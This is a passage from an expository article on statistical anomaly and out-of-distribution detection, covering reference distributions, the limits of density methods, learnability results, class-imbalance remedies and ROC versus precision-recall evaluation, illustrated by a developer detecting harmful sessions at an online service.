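This is more than one half exactly when *h(x)* is greater than ρ. A classifier that always picks the more likely label therefore marks exactly the sessions in the level set as real. Classifiers in practice only approximate this, but Steinwart and colleagues proved that a classifier's error approaches the lowest possible value if and only if its "real" region approaches the level set.

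Practitioners were already inventing artificial anomalies and training a classifier to tell them from real data, and the proof justified this trick. The proof also means the distribution of the artificial data partly defines what an anomaly is. The table shows this with invented numbers for the programs people use to reach the online service.

| Program | Share of sessions | *h* if µ gives each program one third | Guess at attackers' choices | *h* if µ is that guess |
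|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 99.85% | 3.0 | 10% | 10 |
| Remote-control tool | 0.10% | 0.0030 | 85% | 0.0012 |
| Old file-transfer program | 0.05% | 0.0015 | 5% | 0.010 |

With ρ set to 0.002, the file-transfer program is anomalous under the uniform reference and the remote-control tool is normal. The second reference reverses this for the same observed sessions and threshold. Gaussian mixtures, Parzen windows and nearest-neighbour density estimates all implicitly use a uniform reference, so a developer who uses them can adjust only the threshold.

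If the aim is to find harmful sessions, the ideal reference is the distribution of the harmful sessions themselves. Write *a(x)* for the density of harmful sessions, *n(x)* for that of harmless ones and *b* for the base rate, so that the observed density is (1 − *b*)*n(x)* + *ba(x)*. Dividing this by *a(x)* gives *h(x)*. With ρ set to 2*b*, the rule flags a session when

(1 − *b*)*n(x)* ≤ *ba(x)*

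The rule flags a session when sessions like it are at least as likely to be harmful as harmless, and this makes the fewest errors overall. But the developer has no sample from *a*, so she has to guess it, though even a few known attacks would narrow the guess. Steinwart and colleagues stress that a bad guess limits the detector however good the algorithm is. A detector can find its level set almost perfectly and still separate harmful from harmless sessions poorly.

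The experiments by Steinwart and colleagues have the same limitation. One used 16 months of outgoing traffic from a working computer, summarised as 11,664 hourly records with 12 features, such as the number of sessions and the average bytes sent. They compared four methods on two measures that require no labelled attacks: the share of real records that raise an alarm and the share of artificial records accepted as normal. Their own classifier and a Gaussian mixture did much better than a one-class support vector machine and a single Gaussian at nearly all thresholds. However, the artificial records came from a uniform distribution, so the experiment tested how well the methods found low-density hours, not whether any of those hours contained an attack. They acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class support vector machine, which doesn't use a reference distribution.

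### Why a perfect density model is not enough

More data and better models would eventually fix errors in estimating a density. But Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a developer who knew the true density exactly couldn't be sure which events are anomalous.

Suppose sessions last one hour on average and their length in hours, *x*, has density exp(−*x*). At *x* = 10 the density is about 0.00005, so a ten-hour session looks highly anomalous. Now suppose the developer stores *u* = 1 − exp(−*x*) instead of *x*. No information is lost, because she can recover the length as *x* = −ln(1 − *u*). But changing the scale changes the density: it falls where the new scale spreads values apart and rises where it pushes them together. The new density is the old one divided by the rate at which *u* changes with *x*, which is also exp(−*x*):

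density of *u* = exp(−*x*) / exp(−*x*) = 1

Every session now has the same density, including the ten-hour one at *u* = 0.99995, and no threshold can separate it from the rest.

This *u* is a contrived choice, but developers routinely take logarithms of durations, and that also changes which sessions look anomalous.

| Session length | Density of *x* | Density of ln *x* | Density of *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
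| 0.0001 hours (0.36 seconds) | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 10 hours | 0.00005 | 0.00045 | 1 |

A session that lasts a third of a second is among the most normal when the developer measures session length in hours, but it is more anomalous than the ten-hour session on a logarithmic scale.

Only 0.005% of sessions last more than ten hours, whatever scale is used to measure duration. But 0.005% also last less than about 0.16 seconds, so a developer who suspects only the long ones must already have decided that long duration is what matters. Le Lan and Dinh don't object to methods that use the probabilities of chosen groups of events, because whoever chooses the groups makes the assumption openly.

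Le Lan and Dinh propose the principle that, with unlimited data, a detector's verdict on an event should not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions of the event it receives. Density methods violate this principle. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of description can make the true densities follow almost any ranking of events. Restricting the developer to a familiar distribution doesn't help, because with two or more features, a reversible change can swap the densities of a normal event and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

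Their example with coloured pixels needs no such transformation. Nearly all the pixels are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. Anyone would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies. But the near-black pixels are spread over a range of colours about a thousand times larger than the range of the white pixels, so the two groups have the same density. A density detector flags only a few pixels of a particular dark grey, which look much like the black ones.

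These results rule out a guarantee that density methods will work, but they don't show that the methods usually fail. Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely design features to defeat a detector. They worry that features result from a series of choices made without anomalies in mind, such as how a camera is tuned or how far an image is shrunk.

As a remedy, they discuss scoring events by the ratio of two densities, one for normal events and one for a "background" that represents anomalies. Changing how events are described multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The ratio is Steinwart and colleagues' *h* with the reference made explicit, and it requires the same guess about the anomalies.

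### Image models and foreign images

Much of this work followed a failure in deep generative models, neural networks that learn the distribution of complex data such as images. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported on models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihoods (estimates of the density) to photographs of house numbers than to photographs like those in the training set. A detector that flagged low-density images would therefore have accepted the house numbers as especially normal. Le Lan and Dinh cite this among several reports of the same problem, and researchers have offered competing explanations for it.

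One explanation is that the densest point of a distribution can be very different from a typical sample. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours in each of 32 × 32 pixels. If these were independent standard Gaussian values, the density would be highest where all of them were zero. But almost every sample would lie about 55 (the square root of 3,072) from that point, because thousands of values are very unlikely to all be close to zero. An image of all zeros would therefore have a higher density than any real sample and still be an obvious anomaly.

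Nalisnick and colleagues responded with a typicality test, which flags images whose log-density is unusually far from the average in either direction. It would catch the image of zeros. But it still relies on density, so it fails in the same way when a change of description gives every event density 1, because every event then counts as typical.

Other researchers blamed the models for estimating the density badly. One group assumed that the two kinds of image never overlap. A perfect model would then give house numbers a density of zero, so the group concluded that estimation error had caused the failure. Le Lan and Dinh doubt the assumption, because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either set of images makes them overlap. Their simpler explanation is that nobody had reason to expect densities calculated from raw pixels to match people's idea of a foreign image. Both explanations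 can be true, since a model can estimate the density badly and also use an unsuitable description of the images. Several later methods divide the likelihood by that of a background model, for example one based on how well a compression program shrinks the image.

### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined whether an algorithm could learn to detect any anomaly if given enough normal data. They studied out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs from a different source than the training data. In their version, the system also sorts normal inputs into known classes. With only one such class, the task is anomaly detection from normal data.

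They define a "domain" as a normal distribution paired with an anomaly distribution. The algorithm sees samples from the normal distribution only. Its error is

(1 − α) × error on normal events + α × error on anomalies

where α is the share of events that are anomalies. Detection is learnable over a set of domains if, as the training data grow, some algorithm's average error approaches the lowest error that any detector of the permitted type could achieve, at a rate that holds for every domain in the set. Ordinary classification is learnable in this sense for all distributions, provided the permitted classifiers are not too flexible. Fang and colleagues proved that out-of-distribution detection is not.

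The first obstacle is overlap between normal sessions and anomalies. Suppose 10% of normal sessions and 50% of anomalies fall in the same region. Accepting them all adds 0.5α to the error, where α is the share of all sessions that are anomalies, and flagging them all adds 0.1(1 − α). Accepting is better if α is below one sixth, and flagging is better if it is above. The normal training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which choice is right. Knowing α would help, but the developer would also need to know what share of the anomalies falls in the region. The thief who reads records at the clerk's pace is an extreme case of overlap.

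Even when normal and anomalous sessions don't overlap, detection may not be learnable. Any finite set of training sessions leaves gaps, and an anomaly could lie in a gap that later normal sessions would never fill. Fang and colleagues showed that detectors based on standard neural networks can learn to handle every domain without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256 to the power of 3,072 possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so meeting it helps little in practice.

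Detection becomes learnable if the developer can rule out enough possibilities. The simplest way is to assume a minimum distance, τ, between every normal event and every anomaly. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes a procedure that accepts an event only if it could not be an anomaly in any permitted domain consistent with the training data. With a minimum distance, the procedure accepts events within τ of a training example, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector. It never accepts an anomaly, and it accepts nearly all normal events as the training data grow. The theory supports this detector because the minimum-distance condition guarantees its assumption that anomalies lie away from normal events.

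Garov and Chaudhuri also distinguish between needing a fixed amount of data for every domain and needing an amount that depends on the domain. A lack of overlap alone is not enough even under the second, more lenient standard, unless either all the normal distributions or all the anomaly distributions have sufficiently smooth densities. A minimum distance is enough under the lenient standard, and if the normal events also lie within a region of limited size, a fixed amount of data is enough for every domain.

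Fang and colleagues found a more general condition for cases with only a limited number of possible normal distributions. For each of these distributions, a single detector must come close to the lowest achievable error both on normal events and on every anomaly distribution that might accompany them. If two possible kinds of anomaly require incompatible boundaries, no amount of normal data will resolve the conflict. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) obtained similar limits for AUC, which measures how well a score ranks normal events against anomalies without a threshold. They conclude that no algorithm will work everywhere and that different settings need different algorithms.

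These theorems apply to methods that must succeed in every permitted domain, including the worst. Many image benchmarks are much easier, with handwritten digits as the normal data and photographs as the anomalies. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties that make anomalies easier to detect. That is less reassuring for fraud or intrusion detection, because fraudsters and intruders try to make their activity overlap with normal activity.

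### Anomalies inside the normal range

Harmful sessions that look normal individually may still be detectable as a group if they make one kind of session unusually common. Suppose the 20 daily harmful sessions at the online service all resemble a kind of harmless session that normally occurs 25 times a day. If harmless sessions occur independently, their daily count typically varies by about 5, the square root of 25, so a day with 45 stands out. An analyst who opened all 45 would find the 20 harmful ones.

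If the harmful sessions resemble a kind that occurs 10,000 times a day, the daily count typically varies by about 100, which hides the extra 20. The excess grows in proportion to time, but random variation grows only with the square root of time, so a developer could eventually detect the excess. It would reach three times the typical variation after about 225 days, but only if normal behaviour stayed the same throughout. Even then, only one session in 500 of that kind would be harmful.

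The developer also doesn't know which kind of session to count. If she checked 10,000 kinds, about 13 would exceed their expected count by three times the typical variation through chance alone. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, designed a method called SPARKER for this search. It compares a new dataset with a reference dataset that contains no anomalies, and models the relation between them as

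density of new data = density of reference data × exp(*f(x)*)

The function *f* is zero where the two datasets match and positive where the new one has too many events. SPARKER builds *f* from a few Gaussian bumps, five by default for data with many features. The bumps start wide to detect an excess anywhere, then narrow during training to locate it precisely. Competition between the bumps keeps them from all converging on the same excess. Grosso and colleagues limit the number of bumps because a more flexible *f* would fit more of the random variation in harmless data, and a real excess would then have to be larger to stand out.

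Training also provides a single measure of how much the new dataset differs from the reference. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers repeat the whole procedure on hundreds of datasets resampled from the reference. The share of these that differ at least as much gives the probability of seeing such a difference without anomalies.

In one test, Grosso and colleagues added photographs of striped textures to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The neural network that supplied the features confidently assigned the striped images to its known classes, so detectors that look for uncertain classifications tended to miss them. When 1% of the images were striped, SPARKER raised an alarm in 46% of trials, while methods designed to find events outside the normal range did so in less than 20%, all at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In another test, they mixed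 a language model's imitations of lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy* into samples of 1,000 lines. SPARKER almost always detected the imitations when a sample contained 50 of them. Many opened with the same phrase, "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), which never occurs in the poem, so a cluster of them stood out even though a single one could pass for Dante.

The comparison somewhat favours SPARKER. To test a whole dataset with methods that score single events, the researchers averaged the scores over all events, which dilutes a few very high scores. Grosso and colleagues say that distance-based methods are better when anomalies lie in the extreme tails of normal data.

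The 5% false-alarm rate applies to whole datasets, so a developer who ran the test once a day would get a false alarm about once every 20 days. That is far fewer than the 1,000 a day from her session-level detector, but each alarm points to a group of sessions, most of which may be harmless. Harmful sessions at the online service are 500 times rarer than the striped images, so she would need to narrow the data to a small part of the service's activity before testing. She would also need a reference dataset free of harmful sessions. If harmful sessions were already occurring at the same rate of 20 a day when she collected the reference, both datasets would contain them and the test would find no excess.

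## Training with very few known anomalies

After a few months of reviewing alarms, the developer at the online service has a small collection of confirmed harmful sessions. She can now train a classifier to tell them from the rest, instead of modelling only normal sessions. But her data have a class imbalance, meaning that one class has far more examples than the other. The term covers two problems that need different solutions. Harmful sessions are a tiny share of her data, and she may also have very few of them in total.

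### A skewed ratio or too few examples

If reviewers found every harmful session for a year, she would have 7,300 of them and 365 million harmless ones. The ratio would be about 1 to 50,000, but 7,300 examples are enough to train many kinds of classifier. If reviewers found only eight, she could balance the data by discarding all but eight harmless sessions, but she would learn nothing more about harmful sessions by doing so.

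*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) compared 14 detectors on simulated data, which made it possible to vary the numbers of faulty and healthy examples. The best detector depended mainly on the number of faulty examples, and adding healthy ones usually made little difference. With fewer than 20 faulty examples, nearest-neighbour methods that model only healthy data did best. Classifiers and hybrid methods improved greatly with around 30 to 50.

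The results with few examples were also erratic. On the easier of two test problems, the reported bounds on one classifier's AUC were 15.5% and 94.8% with five faulty examples, and 97.6% and 98.7% with 50. (An AUC of 50% means the ranking is no better than chance.) The comparison slightly favours the nearest-neighbour methods, because Wheat and colleagues used the faulty examples to choose those methods' settings. The turning point would differ on harder data.

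For measurements recorded over time, *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that five to seven past failures were needed to train a detector on two benchmarks, and that three or fewer were not enough. Each failure lasts for a while and supplies many measurements, which may explain why so few failures are enough.

### Accuracy and the cost of errors

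The skewed ratio causes trouble mainly when a developer judges models by accuracy. The detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate is 99.90% accurate at the online service, so it would rank below the model that never raises an alarm, which is 99.998% accurate.

A common default builds in the same preference. Many classifiers output a probability, and the software flags an event if it exceeds 50%. This rule minimises the number of errors, so it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated medical data in which 1% of patients had the condition. At the 50% threshold, the median detection rate was 0%, because the models hardly ever gave anyone a probability that high. The models could still rank patients by risk, so lowering the threshold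 made them useful.

The right threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Write *p* for the probability that a session is harmful, *c*_FP for the cost of a false alarm and *c*_FN for the cost of a miss. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*_FP, and raising none has an expected cost of *pc*_FN. The alarm is cheaper when

*p* > *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN)

Suppose a review costs $10 and catching a harmful session prevents $5,000 of damage, a net saving of $4,990. The threshold is 10/(10 + 4,990) = 0.2%, so the developer should flag any session with more than a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful. If the two amounts were equal, the threshold would be the default 50%.

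At these costs, the detector with a precision of 1.8% is well worth running. Its 18 correct alarms save $89,820 a day, while its 1,000 false alarms cost $10,000. But the calculation assumes the service can hire enough reviewers at $10 per alarm. If it can't, each false alarm also takes the place of another review, and the threshold should be higher.

The rule also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in 500 of the sessions given a probability of 0.2% really is harmful.

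### Ways of rebalancing the training data

The usual remedies for class imbalance change the training data or how much each example counts. Undersampling discards harmless sessions at random, often until the classes are equal in size. Oversampling copies harmful sessions instead. It keeps all the information about normal activity, but a model trained on the same few harmful sessions thousands of times may memorise them.

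SMOTE, short for synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new examples. For each harmful session *x*, the algorithm finds its nearest harmful neighbours, often five of them. It picks one, *x′*, and a random number λ between 0 and 1, and places a new session on the line between the two:

*x*_new = *x* + λ(*x′* − *x*)

If one harmful session sent 2 gigabytes in one hour and another sent 10 gigabytes in five hours, λ = 0.25 gives 4 gigabytes in two hours, which is plausible. But if one was at 2 a.m. and the other at 10 p.m., recorded as hours 2 and 22, λ = 0.5 gives a session at noon that is labelled harmful, though it is ten hours from both. SMOTE relies on whatever lies between two harmful sessions being harmful too, but with few examples the nearest neighbour may be a quite different kind of attack.

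Class weights multiply the penalty for errors on harmful sessions and leave the data unchanged. For most algorithms, a weight of 49,999 has the same effect as 49,999 copies of each harmful session, but takes no extra storage.

Focal loss adjusts the penalty for each example according to how well the model already handles it. If the model gives the correct label a probability of *q*, the ordinary penalty is −ln *q*, and focal loss changes it to

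−(1 − *q*)^γ ln *q*

With γ set to 2, a common choice, the penalty for a session shrinks by a factor of 10,000 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, but by only 19% if it gives that label 10%. Millions of obviously harmless sessions therefore have little influence on training, and difficult sessions, whether harmless or anomalous, have relatively more.

### Correcting the probabilities

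All these remedies distort the model's probabilities. If a model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions gives a session a 90% probability of being harmful, the odds of 9 to 1 are correct only where half of all sessions are harmful. At the service, the odds before seeing any evidence are 1 to 49,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds are 9 to 49,999, or a probability of about 0.02%.

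In general, if *b* is the base rate at the service and *r* is the share of harmful sessions in the training data,

correct odds = model's odds × [*b*/(1 − *b*)] / [*r*/(1 − *r*)]

The cost-based threshold of 0.2% therefore corresponds to an output of about 99.0% from the model trained on equal numbers. A developer who applied 0.2% to that model's raw output would flag every session with a true chance above about one in 25 million, which could be nearly all sessions.

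Undersampling and oversampling both fit the formula, because they change how common each class is without changing what its members look like. For class weights, the developer divides the model's odds by the ratio of the weights. SMOTE also changes what harmful sessions look like, so the correction is only approximate. Focal loss needs a different correction, because the size of the distortion varies with the probability. With γ set to 2, the model minimizes its average penalty by outputting about 1.9% for a session with a 1 in 50,000 chance of being harmful.

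The simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues match the formula closely. At an event rate of 1%, balancing the classes should multiply the predicted odds by 99, which raises their natural logarithm by 4.6. The resampled models' median overestimate of that logarithm was at least 4.5. Adjusting a single constant using the original data removed nearly all of the average error.

However, a later simulation study by Carriero and colleagues (2025) covered several learning algorithms and found that standard recalibration could not fully repair the damage, according to *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026).

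A developer who needs only a ranking can ignore the distortion, because correcting it never changes the order of the sessions. Engineers at Google set the threshold by how many cases people can investigate, so the distortion from training on equal numbers of attacks and harmless commands causes no problem there.

### Does rebalancing improve detection?

Distorted probabilities might be acceptable if rebalancing helped a model separate harmful from harmless sessions. *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (Elor and Averbuch-Elor, 2022) tested this on 73 datasets with seven kinds of classifier and five oversampling methods, including SMOTE and three related methods.

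Oversampling greatly helped weak classifiers. For a simple neural network, SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.67 to 0.80. But CatBoost, a modern method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.89 on its own, and none of the five oversampling methods improved on that.

Elor and Averbuch-Elor also explain why so many earlier papers had reported gains. Those papers mostly used weak classifiers, kept the threshold at 50%, or chose SMOTE's settings by looking at the test data. The threshold alone accounts for much of the apparent benefit. At the 50% threshold, CatBoost had an average F1 score of 0.44 (F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1). SMOTE raised the score to 0.53, but so did choosing a better threshold on separate data, with no oversampling. Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend copying the rare examples when a developer can't change the threshold, for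 example in an old system. For strong classifiers, this worked as well as SMOTE.

The medical studies reached the same conclusion. In a case study by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, 20% of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours had cancer. Models trained on the original data detected about 30% of the cancers at a 50% risk threshold. Either resampling the data or lowering the threshold to 19% raised this to between 69% and 75%, and the two methods produced similar numbers of false alarms. AUC stayed at 0.79 to 0.80. But the models trained on resampled data overestimated risk so badly that using them to refer every woman with a predicted risk of 30% or more would have caused more harm, through unnecessary referrals, than benefit.

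Andersen and colleagues retrained published risk models on ten sets of patient data, covering 605,842 patients. Resampling to equal class sizes did not generally improve ranking and usually made the probabilities worse. AUC clearly improved only on the largest dataset, 3.7 million blood-sugar measurements in intensive care, of which 1.85% were dangerously low. Undersampling raised AUC there from 0.88 to 0.91, but a measure that gives more weight to precision fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the gain probably came from cases ranked too low to raise an alarm.

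The evidence against rebalancing is consistent, but it comes from much milder imbalance than the service has. The lowest event rate was 1% in the simulations and 1.85% in the patient data. Elor and Averbuch-Elor also dropped three datasets with fewer than eight rare examples because SMOTE failed on them. Andersen and colleagues tested only rebalancing to equal class sizes, and say that milder rebalancing might do less harm.

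Undersampling is still useful in practice because training on 365 million harmless sessions is slow. The developer could keep every harmful session and a random million of the harmless ones, then correct the predicted odds. But the sample would probably miss some rare legitimate habits. A habit that occurs in one in a million sessions would appear in about one training example and could cause a false alarm every day.

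### What a few labels add

Rebalancing can't make up for having only eight harmful sessions. Semi-supervised methods address that shortage by learning from a few labelled anomalies and a lot of unlabelled data. DeepSAD, for example, trains a neural network to place unlabelled events near a central point and known anomalies far from it. XGBOD instead runs several detectors that need no labels and gives their scores to a classifier as extra features.

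Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets in *ADBench*, which became a standard benchmark. When 1% of the anomalies in the training data had labels, the median AUC was 76% for semi-supervised methods and 61% for ordinary classifiers. With that many labels, most semi-supervised methods beat the best method that used no labels. Most ordinary classifiers needed labels for 10% of the anomalies to do so.

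Labels also helped methods detect anomalies that were repeated in the data. When Han and colleagues copied each anomaly up to six times, the median AUC of methods that did not use labels fell by 16%, because a repeated anomaly starts to look normal. Methods that used labels were almost unaffected.

Some of the same researchers later revised the case for specialised methods. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran over 700,000 experiments with 36 algorithms. The table shows some of their results on tabular data (data in rows and columns). The scores summarise precision across all detection rates, and a perfect score is 1.

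| Method | 1% of anomalies labelled | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevNet (semi-supervised) | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| CatBoost (ordinary classifier) | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| XGBoost (ordinary classifier) | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

DevNet's lead over CatBoost is small at 1% and disappears by 10%. The median method without labels scored 0.37. XGBoost, which combines decision trees as CatBoost does, scored lower than that at 1%, so advice to use an ordinary classifier is poor unless it specifies which one.

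The strongest new methods were tabular foundation models. *Tabular Foundation Models are Strong Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) explains that developers train such a model once on a vast collection of artificial tables. Given a table of labelled rows and some new rows, the model then predicts the new rows' labels without further training. Yao and colleagues labelled the known anomalies 1 and everything else 0. With five labelled anomalies, a foundation model called LimiX scored 0.64, compared with 0.58 for the semi-supervised method PReNet. With only one labelled anomaly, the specialised methods were still competitive.

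However, foundation models need those labels. *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026) reports that one such model, TabPFN, was unstable when adapted to work without labels, especially if the supposedly normal data contained anomalies. It instead proposes training a model from the start on artificial tables made for anomaly detection. *ICLAD* (2026) similarly aims for a single model that adapts to however many labels the user has.

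These benchmarks are easier than the service in at least one way, because anomalies are more common in them. *Universal Semantic Enhancement for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives anomaly rates of 1% to 35% for the 42 *ADBench* datasets it uses, and even 1% is 500 times the service's base rate. The paper comes closer to the developer's situation by providing eight labelled anomalies instead of the customary 30 and including further anomalies in the unlabelled data.

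*ADBench* may also be a weak test of new methods. Röchner and colleagues used it to compare four established detectors with their simple rule, which counts how many of a session's features fall outside the middle 90% of values. With only normal data for training, the rule came second, although the differences were not statistically significant.

Wrong labels are a further risk when so few anomalies are known. Yao and colleagues found that labelling normal events as anomalies did more damage than labelling anomalies as normal. If a model has 20 sessions labelled harmful, and one is an administrator's database restore mislabelled as theft, 5% of its examples of harm are wrong.

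### Borrowed and artificial anomalies

A developer with too few anomalies of her own can borrow some from elsewhere. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) proposed this in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They trained detectors on normal data plus a large auxiliary set of unrelated images or text. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the quantity to minimise, which is in outline

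loss on normal data + λ × loss on auxiliary outliers

where λ sets how much the outliers count. An image classifier with ten classes, for example, learns to label its normal images correctly and to give each class 10% on the outliers. At the service's end of the process, so to speak, an image that gets no clear class is a suspected anomaly.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that this significantly improved detection, including of kinds of anomaly that were not in the auxiliary set. It also made image models less likely to rate images of house numbers as especially normal. But the auxiliary set is again a guess at what anomalies look like. Varied images are easy to find online, but the online service has no comparable supply of sessions from elsewhere, and another company's sessions might differ in ways unrelated to harm.

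Artificial anomalies are easier to obtain than real ones. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) proposes training on known and artificial anomalies together. For example, a classifier trained only on normal sessions and eight known attacks has no data on the rest of the feature space and may treat most of it as harmless. Artificial sessions spread over that space train it to treat sessions there as suspicious, while the known attacks make the boundary between normal and anomalous sessions more precise where those attacks occur.

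Training on artificial sessions spread evenly across the feature space works less well when there are many features. If normal sessions fill half the range of each of 20 independent features, they occupy about a millionth of the whole space. Nearly all the artificial sessions then land far from normal activity, so they do little to help the model detect a thief who imitates a clerk.

### Labels come from anomalies already caught

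The developer knows only about the harmful sessions that an earlier detector flagged and a reviewer recognised, so these are not a random sample of all harmful sessions. Suppose 12 of the 20 daily harmful sessions involve rapid copying of files and eight involve slow theft. If reviewers find ten of the rapid ones and none of the slow ones, the other ten harmful sessions enter the training data labelled as harmless.

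The two missed rapid sessions do little damage because, although they lower the model's probability for sessions of that kind by a sixth, such sessions still rank above harmless ones. But every example of slow theft in the training data is labelled "harmless", so the model learns to let slow theft through. More data of the same sort would only reinforce this.

The developer may not notice, because her test data have the same gap. A model that catches all 12 rapid sessions finds all ten labelled ones, so its detection rate appears to be 100%. The true rate is 60%, and the two unlabelled sessions it catches count as false alarms.

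Yao and colleagues measured how well detectors find new kinds of anomaly. They trained detectors on anomalies far from normal data, then tested them on a mixture of those and new kinds closer to normal. DevNet and similar methods did best when every test anomaly was of a known kind, but fell behind foundation models and decision-tree methods once a moderate share was new. In one dataset, DevNet gave the new kinds scores near zero. Methods that model only normal data performed consistently as the share of new kinds rose, but they were usually no better than detectors that use no labels.

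Even accurate labels can mislead if the anomalies vary widely. Han and colleagues created four types of artificial anomalies. For anomalies that deviate only from their immediate neighbours, a method that compares local densities and uses no labels beat nearly all the methods that used them, even when every anomaly was labelled. A few examples couldn't represent so many deviations. For anomalies that formed tight clusters, a few labels were enough because members of a cluster resemble each other, so labels are most useful against repeated attacks.

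Retraining on each month's confirmed alarms can make the bias worse, because reviewers see only the sessions that the current detector flags. Reviewing random sessions would avoid this, but harmful sessions are so rare that it is hardly practical. Reviewing 500 random sessions a day, at ten minutes each, would take more than ten reviewers and find one harmful session every 100 days on average.

It takes less work to collect examples from sessions that were found without the detector. At the US supercomputing centre, users and other sources reported four of the eleven successful attacks, and a classifier trained only on the network monitor's confirmed alerts would have had no examples of them. The developer can also run a detector that models only normal sessions alongside the classifier, and reserve some of the reviewers' time each day for sessions that only this detector flags.

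## Measuring a detector when positive cases are scarce

The developer at the online service now has several detectors to choose from, each with a different trade-off between missed anomalies and false alarms at every threshold. Researchers often summarize these trade-offs with a single number, the area under the ROC curve, but it is of little use for judging a detector that may flag only a few sessions in every 100,000.

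### The ROC curve and its area

To draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the developer lowers the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plots a point at each threshold, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where no session raises an alarm, to the top right, where every session does. Random scores produce a diagonal line. A perfect detector's curve rises to a detection rate of 100% before the first false alarm.

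The area under this curve, or AUC, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random scores. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Like the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, it doesn't depend on the base rate, so a developer can estimate it from test data in which harmful sessions are far more common than in real use.

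Suppose the scores of harmless sessions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful sessions follow the same curve shifted to mean 3. Subtracting a random harmless score from a random harmful one then gives a difference with mean 3 and standard deviation √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, about 0.98. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) used these two distributions to simulate a classifier that it labelled "excellent".

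| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Correct alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 19 | 100,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 75% | 15 | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 24% | 5 | 100 | 4.5% |
| 0.0018% | 13% | 2.6 | 18 | 13% |

At the false-alarm rate in the last row, a detector that caught 90% of harmful sessions would be correct in about half of its alarms. This detector catches 13% of harmful sessions at that rate.

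The AUC is so high because it weights all false-alarm rates equally, and almost all of them are too high for the developer to use. Rates below 0.0018% take up only 0.0018% of the horizontal axis, so a detector's performance there can change the area by at most 0.000018. Catching 90% of harmful sessions at a false-alarm rate of 0.0018% would require their mean score to be 5.4 instead of 3, which would raise the AUC from 0.98 to 0.99994. With that small increase in AUC, the detector would catch 18 harmful sessions a day instead of two or three.

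Detectors with the same AUC can also detect very different shares of anomalies at low false-alarm rates. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two more classifiers, both with an AUC of 0.8. In the first, the anomalies' scores cluster near the top of the range and the normal scores are spread evenly across it. In the second, the anomalies' scores are spread evenly and the normal scores cluster near the bottom. At a false-alarm rate of 0.0018%, the first would detect 0.007% of anomalies and the second would detect 6.5%.

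### The case for precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve shows the precision at each detection rate, or recall. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that a detector's ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information for a given test set, because every point on one corresponds to a point on the other, except where the detection rate is zero. They also proved that if one detector's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's.

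The two areas can therefore rank two detectors differently only when the detectors' curves cross. In an example by Davis and Goadrich with 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones, one detector ranks over half of the positive cases near the top and does badly on the rest. Its ROC area is lower than another detector's (0.813 versus 0.875), but its precision-recall area is much higher (0.514 versus 0.038).

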